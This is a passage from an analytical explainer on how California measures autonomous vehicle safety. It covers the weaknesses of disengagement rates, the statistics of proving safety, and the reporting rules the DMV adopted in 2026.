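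The calculation shows that something changed but doesn't identify the cause. Nuro may have released worse software, moved its cars to busier streets, begun testing a new vehicle, told its drivers to take over sooner or reported more of their takeovers. Consumer Watchdog calls the results "unsuccessful", which fits only the first explanation. If Nuro had sent its cars to harder streets to prepare for a public service, the higher rate would be a normal result of useful testing.

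A disengagement rate based on a small count is uncertain. Zoox reported 20 disengagements in 1,213,646 miles in 2025, or one every 60,682 miles. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles, calculated with an exact method because the simple formula is unreliable for counts below 30. As a system improves and disengagements become rarer, it becomes harder to tell whether the rate has changed from one year to the next.

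### How harder roads can hide an improvement

Suppose a company drives 100,000 test miles in each of two years. Between the two years, its engineers halve the disengagement rate on both easy and hard roads. The company then moves most of its testing to the hard roads.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Easy roads | 90,000 miles at 1 per 10,000 = 9 | 20,000 miles at 1 per 20,000 = 1 |
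| Hard roads | 10,000 miles at 1 per 500 = 20 | 80,000 miles at 1 per 1,000 = 80 |
| Total disengagements | 29 | 81 |
| Miles per disengagement | 3,448 | 1,235 |

The system is twice as good on every road, but its published figure is almost three times worse, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. The same effect can make an unchanged system look better. If the company had kept its first-year software and driven 99,000 easy miles and 1,000 hard ones, it would have had about 12 disengagements, or roughly 8,400 miles per disengagement.

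An outsider who knew the mileage on each kind of road could correct for this by applying the second-year rates to the first-year mileage. That gives 14.5 disengagements instead of 29, which correctly shows the rate halving. Outsiders could not make this correction from California's reports because, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out, the reports did not record the types of road the cars drove on.

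A change in the roads Nuro drove on could alone account for its figures. If its cars had the first-year rates from the table in both years, an increase in hard miles from about 20% of the total to 76% would produce the entire change from 2024 to 2025. Those rates are invented, so the calculation does not show that Nuro's mix of roads changed this way. Such a shift would be large, but not unrealistic for a company preparing to carry passengers in San Francisco.

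At the time of the first round of reports, Google's cars were averaging one simulated contact every 74,000 miles. *Google releases detailed intervention rates* says that Chris Urmson, who led the company's self-driving project, suggested the rate might stop improving as the cars moved to more challenging places. A company that wanted a good published figure would have had a reason not to move them.

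The same problem arises when a company moves from testing to service. Waymo's Phoenix study covered roads with speed limits up to 45 mph and excluded driverless operation in heavy rain and dust storms. Its results are useful evidence about a robotaxi service on those streets, but they provide no evidence about the freeway lane closures that Waymo's cars began entering in 2026, because the study included no freeway driving.

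### How many miles would prove safety

Counting crashes directly would avoid most of these difficulties, but serious crashes are so rare that it takes an enormous distance to measure them. If a system has an average of F failures per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. For small F this is very close to e^(−nF). Setting the chance at 5% gives

nF = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so n ≈ 3 ÷ F

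Under the rule of three, after n miles without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 ÷ n per mile. If the rate were higher, the system would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to human crash statistics. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so an autonomous fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. They also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate precisely, and to show that the rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers.

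| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| The system's rate is no higher, if it has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The system's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The system's rate is 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

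A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. The last row assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. A single death would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At its autumn 2025 pace of 2 million miles a week, it would reach 275 million by about November 2026. Waymo drove most of these miles in public service, however, so Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that nobody can drive such distances before releasing a system still holds. California's test cars cover about 4.8 million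 miles a year with safety drivers and would need about 57 years to reach 275 million.

If a supervised fleet drove 275 million miles without a death, this would be evidence that the ADS and its safety drivers are safe together, but not that the ADS is safe alone. Every calculation in the table also assumes one unchanging system, while companies update their software many times a year.

Zhao and colleagues object that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything a company knows about its car before the test begins. Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, lets an assessor start with a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the system has met a strict safety target, and then assumes the least favorable details consistent with that belief. If no deaths occur in n miles, the distance needed for 95% confidence is

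n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p₀ − ε)

where θ is the initial confidence, p₀ is the rate the company has to beat and ε is its stricter target. If p₀ is the human death rate and ε is a hundredth of it, an assessor who begins with 90% confidence needs about 69 million miles. One who begins with 50% needs 273 million, almost the same as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. One who begins with 10% needs 476 million.

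This is a more realistic account of how evidence accumulates, but the dispute then becomes whether the initial 90% is justified. A company might justify that figure with a simple, separately verified safety system that can stop the car. It would be much harder to justify the figure for a neural network using simulations the company designed itself. In the discussion thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues conceded in December 2025 that "strong claims remain hard to prove".

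Disengagements are appealing largely because serious crashes are so rare. A company needs about 96 events to measure any rate to within 20%. Nuro had more disengagements than that in each year, while a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have 96 deaths. A company can therefore measure its disengagement rate precisely and quickly, but that rate doesn't measure how often serious crashes happen.

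*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* considers whether a regulator could set a maximum disengagement rate in proportion to the human crash rate. The lowest rate any company reported in California in 2019 was 76 disengagements per million miles. Human drivers have 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, so the company would match them if one disengagement in 40 would have ended in a reportable crash and its safety drivers had intervened whenever they needed to. If 19% would have ended in a contact, as in Google's first report, the company would have about 14 contacts per million miles, though some would be too minor to report. A regulator could not set a sensible limit without knowing what share of disengagements would have ended in a crash.

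### Comparing one company with another

The California DMV warned in February 2026 that its disengagement reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains why data that a regulator collects to monitor companies can be unsuitable for ranking them. It describes four mismatches between such data and a claim that one system is safer than another.

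A construct mismatch occurs when people count something other than the ability they want to compare. A disengagement rate measures how often automated driving ended, but safety depends on what would have happened if it had continued. Comparing Companies A and B in the first table has this problem, even though both report every disengagement honestly.

Disengagement rates are better than raw counts because they account for miles driven. They can still hide an exposure mismatch between companies, because mileage does not show how many opportunities for failure, such as lane closures or stopped school buses, each company's cars met.

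A domain mismatch occurs when someone applies a result outside the conditions that produced it. If one company tests at night on suburban roads and another at midday downtown, their rates measure performance on different tasks. The first company's rate may be a good guide to how its cars will perform in the suburbs at night, but it cannot show that they would do better than its competitor's cars downtown.

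A disengagement rate depends on which events the company counts. Waymo reported to California that it had about one disengagement every 13,200 miles in 2019. In Phoenix that year, it had at least one every 226 miles under the broader definition in its own study. The roads were different, but most of this nearly sixtyfold gap must come from the definition.

The reports also omitted driving on private roads, in other states and in simulation, as well as all driving under a deployment permit. When a company moved its most reliable software from testing into public service, the reports no longer counted that software's miles. The remaining test miles might come from newer, less mature versions, so the company's reported disengagement rate could worsen because it had deployed its best system.

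Lin and colleagues add that the company operating a system usually has the best evidence about it and the strongest interest in the result. They would keep companies in the evaluation because nobody else has the mileage and logs. They propose an "evaluation contract", in which the evaluator first states the claim, then specifies the outcome, exposure, conditions, recording method and comparison that would support it. The proposal is conceptual and contains no safety estimates, so it can help identify a bad comparison but not measure the size of the error.

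In the examples above, definitions can change a rate by a factor of nearly sixty, and the rate on the made-up hard roads was twenty times worse than on the easy ones. A rate two or three times better than a competitor's is therefore very little evidence that a company's system drives better. A gap of several hundred times, such as the one between Google and Mercedes-Benz in the first reports, probably does reflect some difference in how well the systems drove, but even that ratio is not a reliable measure of how large the difference was.

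### One company on the same roads

Disengagement rates are much better evidence when a company compares its own system with an earlier version. If it tests every release on the same routes at the same hours, gives its drivers the same instructions and applies the same rules about what counts as a disengagement, most of the change in the rate should come from the software.

Such a comparison can also produce a result quickly. If one release has 50 disengagements in 100,000 miles and the next has 25 over the same distance, the difference is nearly three standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be chance. A test fleet can drive that far in weeks. Engineers could not learn so soon from counts of injuries or deaths whether a release had helped.

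Zhao and colleagues, who reject the disengagement rate as a safety indicator, accept that many disengagements are near misses and that studying them helps engineers correct faults before they cause a crash. They had also fitted software reliability models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and found that the models could forecast later disengagements. Such forecasts are useful for planning, for example to estimate how much road testing remains. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) similarly follows disengagements over two years of California reports, which list each test vehicle's mileage by month and so can reveal changes that an annual average would hide.

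A falling disengagement rate does not show that the current version is safe. Each update can introduce new faults, and a forecast based on past releases cannot account for a worse release until it starts to fail. A long record of improvement would not have prevented the fault in Waymo's August 2025 release, which led its cars to drive past stopped school buses.

Different kinds of disengagement can trend in opposite directions. During Google's first reporting period, the distance between failures that the software itself detected rose from about 785 miles to 5,300. But *Google releases detailed intervention rates* points out that the takeovers Google considered necessary for safety were becoming more frequent, with 29 of the 69 in the last five months. A combined rate would still have shown improvement, because the detected failures were far more numerous.

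Engineers who test on the same loop for a year will fix the faults that loop exposes, so the disengagement rate will fall faster there than it would elsewhere. A company can check for this by reserving some routes only for evaluating finished releases. If the rate improves on the familiar loop but not on the reserved routes, the software has mostly adapted to the loop.

### Pressure to intervene less

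A company can lower its disengagement rate by improving its software or by having its drivers take over less often. Zhao and colleagues warn that treating the rate as a measure of safety gives companies an incentive to lower the rate instead of improving the system. This incentive is most dangerous when it influences the driver, who has to decide within a second or two whether to take over.

Suppose drivers take over 100 times in 100,000 miles, and two of those takeovers prevent a crash. The company then tells them to give the ADS more time before taking over. Over the next 100,000 miles, they take over only 40 times, but one of the two necessary takeovers comes too late and the car hits someone. The published figure improves from 1,000 miles per disengagement to 2,500, even though the driver would have prevented this crash under the earlier instructions.

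Drivers may learn to delay takeovers without an explicit order from the company if they have to justify every takeover to a manager, or if a bonus depends on a good annual figure. The effect would be hard to see from outside, because waiting too long usually doesn't cause a crash, and each takeover avoided this way makes the published rate look better.

A company has a legitimate reason to ask drivers to wait a little before taking over. An early takeover hides what the ADS would have done, and the company cannot develop its software if drivers interrupt it constantly. But it can let the car continue on a closed course, where the car would hit foam barriers if the driver took over too late, and tell drivers on public roads to take over when in doubt. It can then use replays to judge the software, and judge its drivers by how quickly and well they respond rather than by how rarely they intervene.

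## How test reports have been read and what is replacing them

California published its disengagement reports, and journalists and campaigners used them mainly to rank companies. The state has now replaced the reports with several narrower measures, none of which would reliably detect a car that drives through a closed lane without incident.

### Waymo and Cruise in the rankings

News outlets ranked companies each year by miles per disengagement. Waymo's figure rose from 13,219 miles in 2019 to 29,945 in 2020, and Cruise's rose from 12,221 to 28,520. A reader could easily have concluded that the two systems were about equally good and that both had become more than twice as good in a year.

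Cruise was only 8% behind Waymo in 2019, a gap too small to rank the two companies. Waymo's figure came from 110 disengagements, so it is uncertain by about 19% either way.

Three years later, Cruise and Waymo were faring very differently. In August 2023, days after another state agency let Cruise expand to round-the-clock service, its cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck, according to the California State Assembly. That October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged the victim. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding it. By September 2025, Waymo was providing more than a million passenger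 trips a month in California.

Nobody could have predicted this from the rankings. They described driving with a person at the wheel, who would not have let the car move off with someone underneath it, so they contained no information about what the ADS did after a collision. They also did not measure how candidly a company would describe a crash to its regulator. The two systems may have been similar in 2020 and diverged later, but anyone who used the figures as a forecast would have trusted Cruise about as much as Waymo.

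### Nuro and the 700 miles

In 2026, Consumer Watchdog used the last published reports to argue that Nuro was not ready to supply Uber's robotaxis. It claimed in its headline that Nuro "could not go 700 miles" without human intervention. This treated Nuro's average of 646 miles between disengagements as a maximum. If disengagements occurred at a steady average rate, about 34% of the stretches between them (e^(−700/646)) would have been longer than 700 miles.

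The group has a stronger argument when it objects to how little Nuro had driven. Uber had announced 20,000 robotaxis with Nuro's technology, and Nuro's 157,561 test miles in California were less than a twentieth of Waymo's 3.35 million. However, the group also cites RAND's conclusion that a company would need hundreds of millions of miles to prove its cars safe. Waymo's test mileage was also far below that standard, so the objection applies to both companies.

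The press release was part of a campaign against an Uber-backed ballot measure that would limit the fees injured people could agree to pay their lawyers. It doesn't include a response from Nuro, which might have explained why its average fell.

By the same figures, Zoox drove 60,682 miles per disengagement and Waymo 19,234. A ranking based on them would rate Zoox three times as good as Waymo, which the State Assembly paper calls the only company with a deployment permit. Few people would accept that conclusion, but anyone who cites the ranking when it suits them should be willing to defend all of it. The DMV had warned in its announcement against comparing companies this way.

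### What the last reports left out

The final set of reports covered more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog attributes 4.72 million of them to Waymo, Zoox and Nuro. That is close to the roughly 4.8 million miles that test cars drove with safety drivers, so the group's figures probably exclude driverless testing. If so, all the other permit holders together probably drove only a small share of the supervised miles, and a rate for any one of them would be based on very little driving.

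The largest omission from the test reports was driving in public service, because companies did not have to report disengagements under deployment permits, as the California DMV noted when it published the totals. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between the start of 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly. That is about 22 million miles a year, more than twice the test mileage of all companies combined. Some of those miles may have been tests, but the reports that people relied on to judge automated driving in the state clearly left out most of it.

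The reason for this omission was that a car in driverless service has no safety driver to take over, so a disengagement rate would have meant little. But the state did not require another routine measure of how those cars were driving, apart from collision reports under federal rules.

### Why California dropped disengagements

The DMV initially proposed collecting more information about disengagements. It released early drafts in August 2024 and a formal proposal in April 2025, then revised the text twice before adopting the rules on April 28, 2026.

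The California DMV wrote in its final explanation of the rules that companies were "collectively opposed" to the expansion. They argued that disengagements often happen for routine or discretionary reasons, especially when a safety driver is aboard, and are less closely related to safety than system failures or stranded vehicles. The DMV agreed and abolished the reports. It no longer considers disengagements "the most meaningful metric" of how safely an automated system performs.

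That judgment is sound if it means that a count of takeovers should not be used as a substitute for a crash rate. The argument about routine takeovers is weaker, because the old legal definition covered only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety. The DMV could also have kept a separate category for precautionary takeovers, as its 2025 draft would have done, and warned readers not to add the categories together.

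The DMV lost information about takeovers that happen when nothing has broken when it dropped the reports. For example, if a driver brakes because the car is about to pass between two cones, the car may have made a serious planning error even though every sensor and computer is working.

### What companies must report now

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* contains the new testing duties, and a separate article covers deployment. Most reports are monthly.

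| Measure | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A human takes over, or performs the fallback, because a malfunction keeps the ADS from driving reliably on a sustained basis | Testing with a safety driver, and deployed systems that need a human |
| Immobilization | A driverless vehicle stops in an active lane and cannot continue, so someone must retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless testing and deployment |
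| Hard braking | The ADS brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds and the vehicle slows by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing, with or without a safety driver |
| Miles | The distance each vehicle covers while the ADS is driving | Testing and deployment |
| Crash | Any crash in California that the company must report under the federal order | Testing and deployment |
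| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer's notice of an alleged traffic violation | Testing and deployment |

The first measure closes one gap in the old reports. Companies must now report a takeover in response to a system failure even if a simulation suggests that the car would have been safe without the takeover.

But the company still has to decide whether the driver took over because of a system failure. On the invented test day with six events, only the lidar failure clearly meets the new definition, as under the narrowest reading of the old one. The driver who took over before roadworks was responding to the limits of the ODD, and the driver who braked for the cyclist was responding to a possible danger, but neither had seen a malfunction.

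The rules are less clear about when bad driving by the software counts as a malfunction. The definition includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited". An ADS that misses a line of cones is arguably not driving reliably, but a company could reply that the system is working as designed and the scene was hard. The DMV's list of causes includes construction, weather and the actions of other road users, which suggests that it expects some driving errors to count. A worked example in the rules would have settled this better than a list of causes.

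Each system-failure report gives the time, the location to within about 11 meters and a plain-language description. Researchers can compare the location with published roadworks. The DMV dropped its 2025 draft's requirement to report the software version, so outsiders cannot use the monthly reports to check whether a particular release caused more failures.

### Stranded cars and sudden braking

Immobilization reports should contain far more useful detail than disengagement entries did. Companies must report the road's speed limit, how long the vehicle was stopped before a person drove it, and what the company did to move it. They must also report whether the vehicle blocked emergency responders, was on rail tracks, or was one of several stranded vehicles from the same company within 50 meters.

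That last item would help identify a traffic jam of robotaxis, like the one during San Francisco's power cut. But the definition covers only vehicles that someone has to retrieve or drive, so it would exclude many of the stops in that power cut, where the cars later drove on by themselves. The reporting form is also hard to reconcile with this definition, because a company can use it to record that a remote assistant's command moved the vehicle.

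The hard-braking threshold sets minimums for deceleration (5 m/s²), duration (half a second) and speed lost (3 m/s, or about 7 mph). Braking at 5 m/s² for half a second reduces speed by only 2.5 m/s, so a vehicle has to brake harder or for longer to reach the threshold. Braking at 6 m/s² for half a second would just reach it. The California DMV chose these conditions partly because companies warned that a lower threshold would capture sensible responses and mislead the public.

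A high braking count could still mean that a car responds well to dangerous drivers or that it brakes for things that are not there. The reports should help separate the two, because the company must record what type of object made the ADS brake, or enter "no recognized object". After several rear-end collisions, NHTSA investigated complaints that Cruise vehicles braked hard inappropriately, and it closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall. Regular braking reports might have revealed that pattern earlier.

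Hard-braking reports would show much less about a car that fails to brake. The ADS in Tempe planned only a gentle slowdown in the last fraction of a second before the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, so there would have been no hard-braking event to report. If a safety driver brakes hard to save a pedestrian, that does not count either, because the human did the braking. The 35 mph condition also excludes many city streets, where pedestrians are most common.

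Mileage reports now give the public monthly figures for both testing and deployment, and they list testing with and without a safety driver separately. They do not separate freeways from city streets or day from night, so a failure rate based on them would still not show whether a company had changed where or when it tests.

### A quiet drive through a closed lane

The table applies the old rule and the new ones to three versions of a hypothetical drive. A car on a California freeway at night passes between two cones, drives half a mile past parked equipment and returns to the open lanes. It does not brake hard or touch anything, and no police officer sees it.

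| Measure | Safety driver does not act | Safety driver takes over at the cones | Driverless car in public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old disengagement report | Not reported | Reported if the company judged that safety required the takeover | Not reported |
| System failure | Not reported | Reported only if the company treats the missed closure as a malfunction | Does not apply |
| Immobilization | Does not apply | Does not apply | Not reported |
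| Hard braking | Not reported | Not reported, even if the driver brakes hard | Does not apply |
| Crash | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Notice of noncompliance | None | None | None |
| Miles | Added to the total | Added up to the takeover | Added to the total |

Only the mileage report is sure to reflect the drive at all, and that report would make the company's record look slightly better. The old rule was no better for a driverless car in service, but it gave the company a stronger reason to report the takeover at the cones, so the new rules make the public record of supervised testing worse in that respect.

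Most of the 2026 cases of Waymo cars entering closed lanes probably would not have appeared in California's new reports, even if they had all happened in the state after reporting began. The most likely exception is the car on Interstate 280, because police officers were there to issue a notice. A case would also have counted if the car had become stranded.

The DMV can issue a notice demanding preliminary information when a vehicle operates outside a known limit of its ODD, or when the DMV receives a credible report from the public or another agency. The company must then make a good-faith effort to provide what the DMV asks for, which may include video, the software version and information on every similar incident. These requests can produce better evidence than a routine count. But the DMV has to know about a problem before it can ask, so it may depend on a report from a passenger or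 road worker, or on a company that volunteers the information.

A direct requirement to report every entry into a closed lane would be easy to write. It would miss entries that the car didn't detect and nobody noticed, but companies could find many of those by comparing their cars' routes with records of road closures.

### The gap in the record

The regulations took effect on April 28, 2026, according to *USA*, a notice from the testing and certification company TÜV Rheinland. The reporting duties for system failures, immobilizations, miles and hard braking began 120 days later, on August 26. September was the first full calendar month, and most reports for it were due on October 15. Hard-braking reports are due later, on the thirtieth of the following month.

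The old annual reports covered December through November, and the last published set covered the year ending November 30, 2025. The adopted testing rules do not require a final disengagement report. Unless the DMV requested one separately, there will be no routine figures of either kind for nearly nine months, from December 1, 2025 to August 25, 2026.

The DMV will still get some of the missing information, because a company applying to test without a driver has to report its system failures and hard-braking events from the previous year. Those reports will cover only the companies that apply, and they will not include precautionary takeovers. Researchers will also find it hard to continue the old series, because a difference between disengagements in 2025 and system failures in late 2026 may reflect the new definition more than any change in the cars.

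### How much the required miles can show

According to the law firm Covington's analysis of the rules, a company must log a total of 100,000 test miles for driverless cars, half of them with a safety driver, and one million for heavy trucks, 200,000 of them in California. The company must spread these miles throughout the intended ODD rather than driving them all on the easiest road.

These distances are useful as a minimum amount of experience but are very weak evidence of safety. If a car drove 50,000 miles without a particular kind of failure, its developer could be 95% confident only that such failures occur less than about once in 17,000 miles. At the human rate of 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, a car would have about 0.1 crashes in 50,000 miles on average. A system that crashed ten times as often would still have a 39% chance of completing the distance without a crash, and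 a safety driver who prevented some of the crashes would raise that chance.

The mileage threshold does little to distinguish between companies. Nuro drove more than three times the required distance with safety drivers in 2025, yet Consumer Watchdog used data from that year to argue that the company was unready. The rules also set no maximum number of system failures, so the DMV has to judge the results as well as count the miles.

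Covington points out that the rules give the DMV a lot of discretion in this judgment. The department must be satisfied that a deployed system does not pose an "unreasonable risk", but the rules do not define the term. A numerical limit would be clearer, but it would give companies another figure to manage, and it would be hard to set one that suited both a robotaxi in San Francisco and a truck on an interstate.

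### What goes into a safety case

Companies must also describe their safety case, even when they apply only to test with a safety driver. A safety case begins with a claim, for example that a car can operate safely near freeway roadworks. The company must then break this into smaller claims, for example that the ADS recognizes closures in time, stays out of closed lanes and leaves safely if it enters one by mistake. The company must support each smaller claim with evidence from analysis, simulation, closed courses or the road.

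A reviewer could use this format to find a weakness that a count would hide, even if the company had not had a crash. If the company had tested only closures with cones, the reviewer could ask about a rolling traffic break with no cones. If every safeguard depended on the same detector, as most of those in Waymo's June remedy did, the reviewer could ask what would happen when the detector missed something.

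The DMV lists fourteen subjects for the description, including testing, cybersecurity, fleet maintenance, remote operations and the response to crashes. The account of testing may explain how the company covers both known and unknown unsafe situations, which is the right question to ask about an ODD. However, companies must include the ODD in the safety case only for driverless testing and deployment, not for supervised testing. That exemption is hard to justify because safety drivers may have to recognize the ODD's limits themselves.

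Some commenters objected that California's definition was broader than the one in UL 4600, a standard for the safety of autonomous products. The California DMV kept the requirement but softened it, so a company must describe how its evidence supports its argument but doesn't have to submit all of that evidence. The DMV reasoned that the full material could be long and highly technical, and that no single standard covers every approach.

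That is a practical compromise, but it limits what a reviewer can check. A company can build a coherent argument on poor test results or on a simulator that makes other drivers too careful. The DMV may hire outside experts and ask for more information, and the quality of the review will depend on how often it does. The public may see only a version from which the company has removed what it considers confidential.

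The rules for keeping the case up to date are weaker. A company must apply again to test driverless cars at a different automation level, on a new type of road, in a new area, at different hours, at speeds more than 15 mph higher, without an earlier restriction, or with a different vehicle model. The list does not include new software releases. Waymo's August 2025 release, which led its cars to pass stopped school buses, would not have required a new application for any of these reasons.

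The DMV had proposed that companies send it a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. It dropped the proposal because commenters said that "material" was unclear and that reporting every change would be a burden. Requiring new test miles after every update would be unworkable, since companies release software often. But the department could have asked for notice of changes to a few named functions, such as responding to school buses or recognizing lane closures.

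The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires a company seeking deployment to certify that its vehicles are "designed to be incapable" of driving themselves outside their stated ODD. A company can support that certification much more easily for a freeway, which a map can exclude, than for deep water or a newly closed lane. Because the certification is about design, a company can sincerely certify a vehicle that later fails to recognize the boundary.

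### Heavy trucks

Trucks face extra restrictions because the same mistake can do more damage in a heavier vehicle. Driverless trucks may use only routes that are legal for their size and weight. They may use local streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less only on a direct route to places such as depots, terminals and charging stations. The rules bar household movers, oversize loads, bulk liquids and hazardous cargo that requires a warning placard.

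When a road is closed, the official detour may be too low, narrow or weak for a truck, a problem robotaxis seldom have. In that case, the California DMV requires the company to make sure the truck can park legally and to have the detour assessed before the truck takes it. Staff are not allowed to choose an alternative route from an ordinary consumer map alone. These rules are sensible for a known detour, but the truck still has to recognize the closure in time to stop.

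Truck miles from other states count only if the ODD there is the same as or comparable to the company's intended ODD in California. The DMV will compare road types, speeds, climate, signs and traffic. It needs to make this comparison strictly, because half a million miles on flat, dry interstates would provide little evidence about a steep mountain road in winter.

Truck developers also publish their own measures. PlusAI, which develops automated driving software for trucks, has cited 92% autonomous coverage. If that is a share of distance, a human would drive 40 miles of a 500-mile trip. The figure could help a freight company estimate how much labor the system might save, but judging safety requires knowing which 8% the software did not drive. If humans handled every work zone and difficult merge, coverage could be high without any evidence of how the software performs on the hardest parts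 of the route.

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) described the new rules as the most comprehensive in the country. The California Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, vowed to challenge them in court, and Covington also reported that state and federal policymakers had promised to overturn them. A threat to sue does not suspend a regulation, so companies had to prepare for the rules while opponents tried to change them.

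### Restrictions and police notices

Before 2026, the DMV could suspend or revoke a permit but could not order anything milder, so in August 2023 it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. It can now reduce a company's fleet, hours or ODD, or require someone to be in the vehicle. It can impose these limits immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before it could finish investigating.

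The DMV can restrict a company's driverless cars before anyone is hurt. This matters for closed lanes, where a car can repeatedly endanger workers without hitting one. The DMV cited an imminent hazard when it barred driverless Waymo cars from freeways in November. A limited restriction also makes it easier to act early, because the department doesn't have to shut down a company's whole service over a problem on one type of road. The company can demand a hearing, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied that the problem has been solved. The rules let the DMV decide how many safe encounters would be enough.

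Since July 1, 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when an autonomous vehicle appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it as urgent. The California State Assembly points out that the notice carries no specified penalty. A human driver with a series of tickets would face fines and could lose their license.

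The notices can still be valuable because someone outside the company decides that something went wrong, but this also makes them depend on where police happen to be. After a traffic stop, the officer does not have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the DMV relies on the company to forward it. In other cases, such as when the officer cannot stop the vehicle, the officer must notify both the company and the DMV.

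### What companies changed in the draft rules

The DMV's explanation shows that the rules became narrower in several places after companies commented on them.

| Proposal | Objection | DMV's response |
|---|---|---|
| Expand disengagement reports | They include routine takeovers and have little connection to safety | Abolished the reports |
| Explain the causes of every hard-braking event and the steps taken to fix them | Staff would have to review each event by hand | Dropped the explanations but kept the power to investigate |
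| Give the number, location and response times of staff who retrieve stopped vehicles | These change with demand and area | Required only a description of their roles |
| Answer requests for information within fixed deadlines | Companies need time to investigate | Allowed a reasonable time, which can be shorter in an emergency |
| Let outside experts review safety cases | They might disclose confidential information | Kept the power and promised binding confidentiality agreements |

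Some of these changes improved the rules. An engineer who has to write a long account of every hard stop has less time to investigate the few that reveal a fault. Fixed deadlines could also have encouraged quick but incomplete answers.

The change to retrieval staffing looks less wise. City dispatchers had trouble getting Waymo cars moved during San Francisco's power cut, yet the rules adopted four months later do not require companies to state how quickly they can retrieve a car. They do require companies to connect emergency calls to a person within 30 seconds and to explain how they decide how many remote assistants they need. These requirements should shorten the wait for an answer, but not necessarily the wait for someone to come and drive a stranded car away.

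### Federal crash reports

NHTSA has collected reports of crashes involving automated driving systems under a federal order since 2021. California now requires the full federal report for every such crash in the state, and will keep requiring it in the same format even if the federal order ends.

Companies reported 927 crashes nationally in the 12 months before June 2026, according to the California State Assembly. California, Arizona and Texas accounted for 2,024 of the crashes reported since 2021, nearly all of the total. Over the same period, companies reported two deaths and 218 crashes with injuries, of which 183 caused minor injuries and seven caused serious ones. Roughly nine reports in ten involved no injury.

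A crash rate calculated from these numbers would make automated cars look worse than human drivers even if they drove exactly like people, because the federal reports include minor contacts that human drivers often never report. At its autumn 2025 pace of 2 million miles a week, Waymo alone would have driven about 104 million miles in a year. Dividing the 927 crashes by that distance gives about nine per million miles, nearly five times the human rate of 1.9 reported crashes. This calculation also includes other companies' crashes without their mileage, and it assumes a constant weekly pace although Waymo's fleet had grown.

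The reports also do not establish fault. According to a study cited in the State Assembly paper, rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. In many of these, the driver behind probably followed too closely or reacted too late, but an automated car that brakes sharply for no reason can also cause a rear-end collision. For test vehicles, investigators can now compare the crash report with the hard-braking report to see whether the ADS had recognized an object before it braked.

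### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers comes closer to answering the question most people have. The company's figures cover driving with no human at the wheel, so nobody has to guess what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over. They are much stronger evidence than any disengagement rate, and critics should not dismiss them just because the company produced them.

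The comparison still depends on the human crash rate that Waymo uses. A fair benchmark would come from the same cities, roads and hours, and would count crashes of the same severity. People drive more on freeways than Waymo's cars have, and a taxi may spend more time downtown at night than a private car. Researchers can adjust for some of these differences, but minor crashes are harder to compare than serious ones because many human drivers do not report them.

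The other difficulty is the small number of crashes. Suppose human drivers would have had 60 serious crashes over the distance Waymo drove, and Waymo had three. That is a 95% reduction, but with only three events the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 99%. Even the lower end would be a large improvement. The same total would be much weaker evidence about a road type that made up 2% of the driving. If the human crash rate were the same there, human drivers would be expected to have only 1.2 serious crashes, and a fleet no better than them would have a 30% chance of having none.

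Answering the DMV's question about freeway work zones therefore requires separate figures. Companies that still test with safety drivers cannot make such a comparison for the ADS alone.
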